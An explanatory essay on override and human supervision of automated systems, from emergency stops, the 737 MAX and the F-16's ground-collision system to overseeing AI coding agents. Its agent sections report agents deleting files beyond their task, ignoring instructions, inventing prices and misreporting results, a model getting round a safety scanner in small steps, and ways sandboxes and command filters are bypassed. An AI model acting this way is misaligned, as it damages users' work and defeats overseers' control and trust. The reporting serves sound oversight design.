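Even a good emergency stop button is slow because someone has to press it. If the colleague takes one second to hit it and the arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second, the arm travels 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. Braking evenly over another 0.3 seconds adds about 0.2 metres. By then the worker may already have a broken wrist. Preventing the injury requires a fence or a sensor, though the button can keep it from getting worse.

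ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, treats them as an addition to guards, not a replacement. It requires the stop to override every other function in every operating mode. The machine may cut power to its motors immediately (a category 0 stop) or brake under power and then cut it (category 1), which suits a heavy arm that would otherwise keep swinging. The button must stay in until someone releases it by hand, and the machine must then stay stopped until it receives a separate restart command.

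ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers protective stops as well as emergency stops. A safeguard triggers a protective stop when, for example, someone steps through a light beam. After some protective stops, the robot may resume by itself once the person has left. Resuming automatically after an emergency stop would be dangerous, because the sensors may not have detected the problem that made someone press the button.

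When a robot arm carrying a crate catches a worker's sleeve, cutting the power is safe because the arm does no further harm once it is still. This assumes that the gripper doesn't drop the crate and that the worker can free her sleeve with the power off. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so an override has to disable the faulty function and leave the pilots everything else they need to fly.

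### The 737 MAX and the command that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail (the stabiliser) to push the nose down. It relied on one angle sensor at a time.

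On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed. The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the electric stabiliser switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each input, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

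The pilots could cancel each command, but this did not stop the software from issuing another, so they had to reverse each one almost completely. If a crew undoes only four-fifths of each command, after five commands the aircraft is as far out of trim as if they had ignored one.

Another control, a pair of cutout switches, did stop MCAS for good by disconnecting the motor that moved the stabiliser. The switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew then had to turn the stabiliser by hand. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault and noticed the repeated trimming. They used the switches to disconnect the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. They then flew to their destination and landed.

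On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the trim motor back on to make them. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

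Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual be updated with a description of the fault and an instruction to leave the switches off. The Ethiopian crew seem to have followed this advice at first. But using the cutout to override the fault also took away the easiest way to repair its effects.

### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It did so partly because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, trim against it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

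Boeing also put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had several problems at once and no indication of which mattered most, whereas the simulator pilots had only one, which they could identify from a wheel turning beside them. According to the NTSB, the crews of all three flights responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

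The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its findings don't show how much a better-trained crew might have changed the outcome. The crew that landed safely showed that recovery was possible, but one recovery in three is a poor record for a failure that Boeing expected any trained crew to handle. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond promptly to a failure consider every alert that could accompany it.

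The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. MCAS may now push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never by more than the pilots can counter with the control column. The once-only limit is the important change for pilot override, because MCAS no longer reverses the pilots' correction.

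### Two contradictory orders over Überlingen

A crew can also override a good instruction from a machine because a person has told them to do the opposite. This happened before a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two aircraft with TCAS are on course to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The pilots must fly these orders, called resolution advisories, themselves.

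The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. The journalist David Learmount reports from the flight recorders and control tapes that the crew obeyed within seven seconds. While they were descending, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his order, which may have confirmed their decision. A more urgent TCAS advisory to climb came 28 seconds after the first, and they ignored that too. Meanwhile, the 757's crew had followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* puts the collision eight seconds after the Tupolev's last advisory.

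Ignoring one of a pair of coordinated orders is worse than ignoring ordinary advice. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757's descent would still have moved the two aircraft apart. Because the Tupolev also descended, the 757 crew's correct manoeuvre put the aircraft on a collision course. The controller could not have accounted for this because the Tupolev's crew never told him about their advisory.

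The crew had some excuse because international rules did not address conflicts between TCAS and a controller, although US regulations told pilots to follow TCAS, as James Albright recounts in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012). There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. By Albright's account, they missed by 35 feet, and only because the pilots saw each other.

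The German investigators insisted that crews need clear instructions because, as FlightGlobal quotes them, TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, "and that is to follow". In late 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require crews to follow an advisory even when a controller says otherwise. Controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports an advisory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol says crews may depart from an advisory only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

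With a priority rule like this, pilots don't have to work out whom to believe with half a minute left. But they can still disobey it, and a crew already descending on a human's orders has to switch to a climb. Airbus has since offered autopilots that can fly the advisory, so the crew has to act only to reject it.

### An aircraft that overrides its pilot

The US Air Force went further with the F-16 fighter, whose pilots sometimes flew undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lost consciousness, became disoriented or fixated on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004.

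Engineers tried six different warning systems on the F-16 before automatic collision avoidance, according to Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and spoke to Air Force Magazine. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often went off so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flying hour had not changed.

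The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to meet the terrain, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

The ground-collision avoidance system prevents nuisance alarms mainly through its timing. Burns's team found that test pilots flying at the ground from many angles didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers set the system to act when the pilot would have only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. An alert pilot has normally pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts one. A pilot who notices the danger only at that point is unlikely to save the aircraft alone.

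Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can bear, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose comes last in the ranking because experience with the six warning systems had shown that pilots turn off safety devices that get in their way. The engineers must therefore accept some crashes that an earlier and more intrusive intervention could have prevented.

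The pilot sees converging arrows on his display and hears a warning before the system acts, and he can end the recovery at any time or disable the system. Fabara also describes a control that lets a disoriented pilot start the recovery himself. Most pilots will rarely need it, but it is a clever addition because a pilot who knows he is confused can use it before the last second.

Before the Air Force adopted the system, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and, according to Shapiro, no failures. Those results can't rule out a failure rate as high as about one in 560, because when no failures occur, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The trials were also planned, whereas real emergencies can involve damaged sensors and pilots who do unexpected things.

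### Counting the pilots it saved

In the latest published count, from 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's own page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same totals.

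Other totals differ, partly because they are older and partly because they count different things. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In November 2022, an Air Force safety official quoted in *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022) counted 15 people saved. The three additional people were probably pilots of another fighter, the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system with a fixed minimum altitude.

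Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three of those incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the pilot heard the alert at 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered by himself. The Safety Center judged that he was disoriented and would probably have hit the water or gone below his minimum altitude without the alert. That may be right, but nobody can check what would have happened without it.

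The count of 13 saved pilots may also overstate the deaths prevented, because some pilots survive crashes. The 34 crashes before 2005 killed 24 people, or about 0.7 per crash. At that rate, 12 more crashes would have killed eight or nine people. This estimate is rough and may be too low, since the pilots the system rescues may be less able to eject than average.

Above all, a count of saves leaves out the crashes, so the twelve saves can't show how well the system works without the number of F-16s that had it and still hit the ground. The old record averages 2.6 ground collisions a year, while the system has saved about one aircraft a year. Comparing these rates doesn't show what share of collisions the system misses, because the fleet and its flying hours have changed, many F-16s lacked the system for years, and a pilot who pulls up on seeing the arrows may not be counted.

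Comparing the number of ground collisions per flying hour in aircraft with and without the system would settle the matter. The Air Force has lacked such rates before. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence for the programme in 2003, he found that the accident study did not account for flying hours. Once he added them, the pattern was clear enough for him to win approval for the system.

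The published counts don't include such a rate. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, says that the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the newer F-16s, which the Air Force fitted first. He is probably in a position to know, but he works for the laboratory that developed the system. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes describes its capability, not a measured reduction.

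Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Two F-16 pilots without the system died in ground collisions in late 2014, just as the Air Force began installing it. A pilot whom the system had saved wrote that it might have saved them too. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation of the system. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight software for testing in July.

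### When a driver nudges the wheel

Drivers override partial automation in much less dramatic ways, usually to move over a little. *Cooperative steering*, the kind of shared steering described earlier, keeps the automation on while they do this. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems are cooperative. Tesla's Autopilot stops steering when the driver steers, and she has to switch it on again. GM's Super Cruise also stops, but it can resume by itself, sometimes after a delay, once she returns to the centre of the lane and stops steering.

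Most owners of each of the four makes believed that their system kept helping them steer. Many Tesla and GM owners were wrong about this, which is dangerous because a driver who moves over to pass a lorry and then lets go of the wheel may think the car is steering when it isn't.

The owners then watched videos from a driver's point of view and said what they would do. The table compares owners of cooperative systems with the other owners.

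| Scene | Would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Passing a trailer that touches the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a trailer that has been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences, so a 40% reduction could mean a drop from 50% of owners to 30%, or from 5% to 3%. They are also based on what people said rather than on observations of their driving.

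Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most of them thought it stayed on when they steered. Mueller says the design may influence people's habits without their noticing, which is possible, but buyers of Fords and Nissans may also differ from buyers of Teslas and GM cars. Each side of the comparison includes one hands-free system and one hands-on system, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the results.

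The survey is a modest reason to prefer cooperative steering. It also shows that resuming after an override isn't always wrong. The 737 MAX pilots trimmed against MCAS because it was wrong, and it should have stayed off. But a driver who moves away from a lorry has no objection to the automation and would be annoyed to lose it. A car can't detect her reasons, but it can treat a gentle push on the wheel as an adjustment and a hard swerve or a stamp on the brake as a cancellation. It then has to show her which of the two it has applied.

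### Testing an override

A designer can check most of this before anyone depends on the machine.

| Test | How to run it | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| One-step action | Ask people to stop the machine in the dark, in gloves, with one hand full | Anyone needs a second step or has to search for the control |
| No hidden re-engagement | Override it, let go, and keep the false sensor reading in place for ten minutes | It resumes without telling the person |
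| Visible confirmation | Straight after an override, ask who is in control | People give the wrong answer or have to try the controls to find out |
| Rehearsal under load | Cause the fault at its source, with every alarm that follows, while people are busy | They respond late or deal with the wrong alarm |
| Mistaken override | Have people override a machine that is working properly | They can't get back to a safe state in time |

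Results on the last test should decide how easy the override is to use. Let *q* be the share of overrides in which the machine really was wrong, *L* the loss that a justified override prevents, and *M* the loss that a mistaken one causes. Allowing overrides does more good than harm if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *M*

If a needless stop of a packing-line robot costs £500 and a serious injury costs £1 million, a stop button is worth having even if only one press in 2,000 prevents such an injury. The button should therefore be large, red and within everyone's reach. When a flight crew receives an advisory from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, wrongly overriding it and wrongly following it can both lead to a mid-air collision. Overriding is therefore worthwhile only if the crew is right more than half the time, which is unlikely when they can't see the other aircraft.

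An F-16 pilot may need to cancel an automatic ground-avoidance recovery because the map is wrong or another aircraft is directly above. But if he cancels a correct recovery, he has less than a second to change his mind. Cancelling should therefore take a single deliberate action other than pulling on the stick, because a frightened pilot will pull on the stick anyway.

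## Supervising software agents

A developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop to a new payment service. The agent, a program built on a large language model, can read and edit files, run commands and use websites. It might take 200 actions in 20 minutes, with the same access to her computer that she has.

A supervisor can't read a software agent's output as fast as the agent produces it, and the output often doesn't show important effects. A command to install a package takes one line, but the package may run a script that deletes files elsewhere on the computer. The result can also look right when it isn't. For example, a new payment page may load and pass its tests but fail to handle refunds.

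Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, or of weaknesses that would let them. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports gave details, 42% of these cases involved files outside the project and 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. In 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The reports show how agents do harm but not how often, because people rarely post about sessions that went well.

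### Errors that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

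People readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
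| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(The other two fixes came about without a targeted test.)

The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people checked without asking what could be wrong. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

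Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

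Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across defects, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But four of the six outputs were faulty, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be of a good agent at work.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limiting the agent's access before it starts is the safeguard that depends least on anyone's attention. The developer can give the agent a copy of the shop's code and a test account with the payment service, but no access to the customer database. The agent then can't delete real orders, even if it badly misreads her request.

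Coding agents usually have three kinds of limits, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of each failing. The first restricts the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files. It often doesn't apply to commands, so an agent that isn't allowed to open a file with its reading tool can display the same file with a command (77 reports). The second is a filter that looks for dangerous commands, but it may recognise only some of the many ways to delete a file (52 reports). The third is a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands run. Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as building the program, and still let the agent damage whatever is inside (41 reports).

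Written instructions are even weaker. In 56 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the text available to the model after the software condensed a long session, so a model that follows instructions more reliably would not solve the problem.

People are also tempted to remove limits that get in their way. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users should therefore be able to loosen a limit easily for one folder without loosening it for everything.

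### Agreeing on a plan

Some agents propose a plan before they begin, when a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. For example, "Replace the old payment code" could mean deleting it or keeping it for refunds on past orders, and the developer can settle the question in one sentence.

A good plan doesn't guarantee good work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks on websites, accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. An agent with a sensible plan to look up an aquarium's ticket prices and compare them with an annual pass can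 still make up a price it couldn't find.

Plans also change during a task. Magentic-UI ran into unforeseen obstacles, and participants changed their minds when they saw partial results. Several wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the last one. If the developer approves a plan to edit the payment folder, that approval shouldn't extend to a later version that also edits customer accounts. One way to enforce this is to limit the agent's permissions to what the approved plan covers, so that it has to ask before touching anything else.

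### Approval prompts

Approval prompts let a person refuse an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent by default asked for approval before every file change and command. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

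According to an Anthropic figure quoted in *Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The number of people who avoid the prompts altogether is more informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users have bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

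Users let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's 2026 usage research, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reproduced by The Greek Courier, Anthropic suggests that trust is growing but cautions that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste. The trust could be well calibrated if these users have learned which jobs the agent does reliably, but the approval figures don't measure this.

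Zhong and colleagues count user review as a cause in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision; a few reports involved both. Prompts might not have prevented the 80 cases, since a user clicking through hundreds of them might have approved the harmful action too. The reports also leave out the times when a person read a prompt and refused, because people have little to report when no harm occurs.

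The remedy for uninformative prompts is clearer, which is to describe what the command will do in plain language. In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense script with error handling and a search at the end. It also included an option to stop asking about that type of editing command, which would have let the agent edit any other file the same way. "Change one word in this file" would have been much easier to judge. For the payment job, the developer would learn far more from "Delete 14 files from the order archive, with no backup" than from the command itself. However, software often can't work out what a command will do without running it.

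Anthropic has responded by making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a language model allows or blocks each action, and the software sets aside any earlier permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic says its own and third-party research suggests this is safer than how people typically handle prompts. That is plausible, but a typical user who clicks "approve" without reading is easy to improve on. Designers would learn more from comparing auto mode with a person who sees only a few prompts and has time to read them.

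### How many actions a person can review

Two of the 200 actions in the payment job are harmful. If the developer reviews all 200, she gets tired and catches perhaps 40% of the harmful ones, or 0.8 on average. If software instead picks out 20 actions for her, including 80% of the harmful ones, she may be fresh enough to catch 90% of those. She would then stop an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 harmful actions, almost twice as many, while reviewing a tenth as many actions.

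The gain depends on how well the software chooses. Twenty actions picked at random would include only 10% of the harmful ones on average, and she would stop an average of 0.18 harmful actions. To match a tired review of all 200 actions, the selection has to include at least 44% of the harmful ones (0.4 / 0.9). The other 180 actions go ahead with no human review, so the software should be especially inclined to select irreversible ones.

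*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores the same trade-off with a simulated reviewer and 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand, about two-thirds of them as dangerous. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go for review |
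|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in every case. But as Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to data from real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, but a person can take a break or hand over to a colleague. Designers can't use 64% as a target, especially for an agent whose actions are nearly all safe.

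The simulation also suggests that it is hard to choose which actions to flag. Turan had a language model score each action for risk, but catching every dangerous action with these scores meant flagging nearly every safe one too. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge, so a model might do better on ordinary work. Even so, the 80% in the example above may be optimistic.

Fatigue also helps an attacker, who can hide a harmful action among many harmless ones. With *C* set at 25, a policy that sent 88% of harmless actions for review let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% kept the simulated reviewer fresh until about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a good reason not to fill a reviewer's queue with trivial requests.

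### Records that help people find errors

After a run, the developer can read a record of what the agent did. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because it may repeat the agent's mistake. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant believed the record of a pizza order, which listed three items as added to the basket when it held only two.

That study gave 12 employees of a large technology company Magentic-UI's full record, which listed the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found the record long and repetitive. Working with the agent, they got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium tickets with annual passes. In six of the comparisons, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached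 the right answer.

The second study, also with 12 people, compared three shorter records: a flowchart of the steps, a written explanation that linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist that listed the task's requirements separately from the agent's assumptions. One such assumption was that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium. With each design, each participant judged three answers, two of which were wrong.

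| Record | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Explanation with screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The flowchart probably did worst because a sensible sequence of steps reassured people without showing whether the agent had carried them out properly. The checklist gave them something specific to compare with the answer. But each design came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to their difficulty. The researchers also prepared the records by hand and ticked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, which can make a false claim more convincing.

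For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original record (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). The sample was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. A team that measured only speed and users' confidence would have judged the interface a success, even though people still missed errors.

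For the payment job, a useful record would start with the agent's assumptions and anything it failed to find or test. A note such as "Assumed that refunds go through the old system; did not test a refund" would point the developer to the likely fault. The full log should stay available, since participants often went back to it when a summary left them unsure.

### Interrupting a run

Anyone watching an agent can also stop it or correct its course. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users interrupt about 5% of steps and experienced users about 9%, even though experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to stepping in when needed. That may well be right, but the figures don't show whether users stopped the right actions or how many bad ones they let run.

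Many users won't watch their agents work. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the system running while they did something else, and one person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A person supervising several agents also needs time to learn what each has been doing, which reduces how many they can handle, as it does with robots.

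Interruptions are probably most useful early in a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and a median of another 67% of the run passed before the failure became visible. In a run of 100 steps, a mistake at step 18 might not show until about step 85. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

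Software could look for such contradictions and alert the user. Wang and colleagues think a separate program that judges the unused evidence would catch many of these failures. But they didn't build one, and they studied only failed runs, so they couldn't measure how often it would interrupt a run that was going well. They also relied on a language model for the labelling, although its findings could be compared with human labels for most of the runs.

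OpenAI adopted a related measure after problems with a model trained to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that limited use inside the company exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access. In one case OpenAI describes, the model got round an automatic scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, and it wrote in its comments to the user that the steps were meant to do this. A check on single actions couldn't detect the pattern, and an approval prompt for each step would have had the same weakness.

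OpenAI then added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and what those actions are leading to. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that people overseeing long sessions can now review the model's activity and receive alerts. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI also replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum, but a monitor that catches them could still miss new ones. An alert also has to arrive before the damage is done, or stop the agent until someone responds.

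### Undoing what the agent did

If a person can reverse an action, she can judge it by its results instead of guessing its effects from the command. Developers already use version control, which stores earlier versions of their code. But Zhong and colleagues point out that it misses files outside the project and any that developers have told it to ignore, and that an agent can delete the stored history. Developers should at least keep a backup that the agent can't write to.

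Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. The agent works as if it were changing the real files, but YoloFS holds every change aside until the user accepts it. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files it has created, changed or deleted, so it can go back and try something else. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes together, and the agent can't accept its own changes.

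Holding changes aside doesn't protect secrets, because nobody can undo an agent's reading of a password. YoloFS therefore lets the user set rules for each location, such as "read only" or "deny". If the agent tries to open a file covered by an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the agent and names the file. The user can turn her answer into a rule that applies whatever command the agent uses. These prompts avoid much of what makes ordinary ones uninformative.

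The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a command to tidy the code's formatting also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, none of the four coding agents tested reliably avoided the damage. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these three, a script copied the program to a new location and then deleted the original.

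YoloFS still held back the changes in those three tasks, so a user could have rejected them. No users took part, so it is unknown whether they would have done so. A list entry such as "source folder deleted" is clearer than the name of a script. But the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file would be harder to spot among 400 changed ones. The list also shows which files have changed, but not whether their new contents are right. A developer could see from it that the agent had rewritten the refund code, but not that refunds no longer worked.

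On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. OpenAI's Codex did as well without YoloFS, with 100% and 0.4. A program answered the prompts and allowed everything, so the tests show that YoloFS can prompt users less often than most of the agents tested, but they don't show that people answer its prompts better.

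An undo system can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Undoing a change may also leave its cause in place. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, much as the 737 MAX software kept repeating a command that the pilots had reversed. After an undo, the developer needs to correct the plan or the instructions before she restarts the agent. An approval prompt is still worth the interruption before an action that reaches the outside world, such as sending a refund.

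### Signs that oversight is failing

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about fading attention and skill to people who supervise software agents. They propose several signs that could help an employer notice the decline, but they did not test them, and most of the signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Proposed sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same | The reviewer has become quicker at the job |
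| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
| The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The record already contains it |
| The reviewer misses errors planted in the agent's work | The planted errors were unrealistically hard |

*Looks Fine to Me* gives some idea of how useful these signs would be. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Review time therefore seems promising, but part of the difference was time spent fixing the defect after finding it. Counting checks would have been nearly useless, because participants did extra checks in 65 of the 71 cases. Those who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking, so an employer could be wrong to treat an idle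 keyboard as a sign of inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. If a company requires at least three minutes per review, some reviewers will wait three minutes and click "approve". They also suspect that approvals from tired reviewers could be used in training and teach agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This worry is reasonable but so far speculative.

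The best of these signs is whether a reviewer catches planted errors, a test suggested earlier for people overseeing systems under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. With a software agent, planting errors is safer if the software holds all changes until the end. If a reviewer misses several, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a different task or more training. Some of the planted errors should pass the automatic tests, since a reviewer who catches only what the tests already catch adds little.

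## Measuring whether a countermeasure reduces accidents

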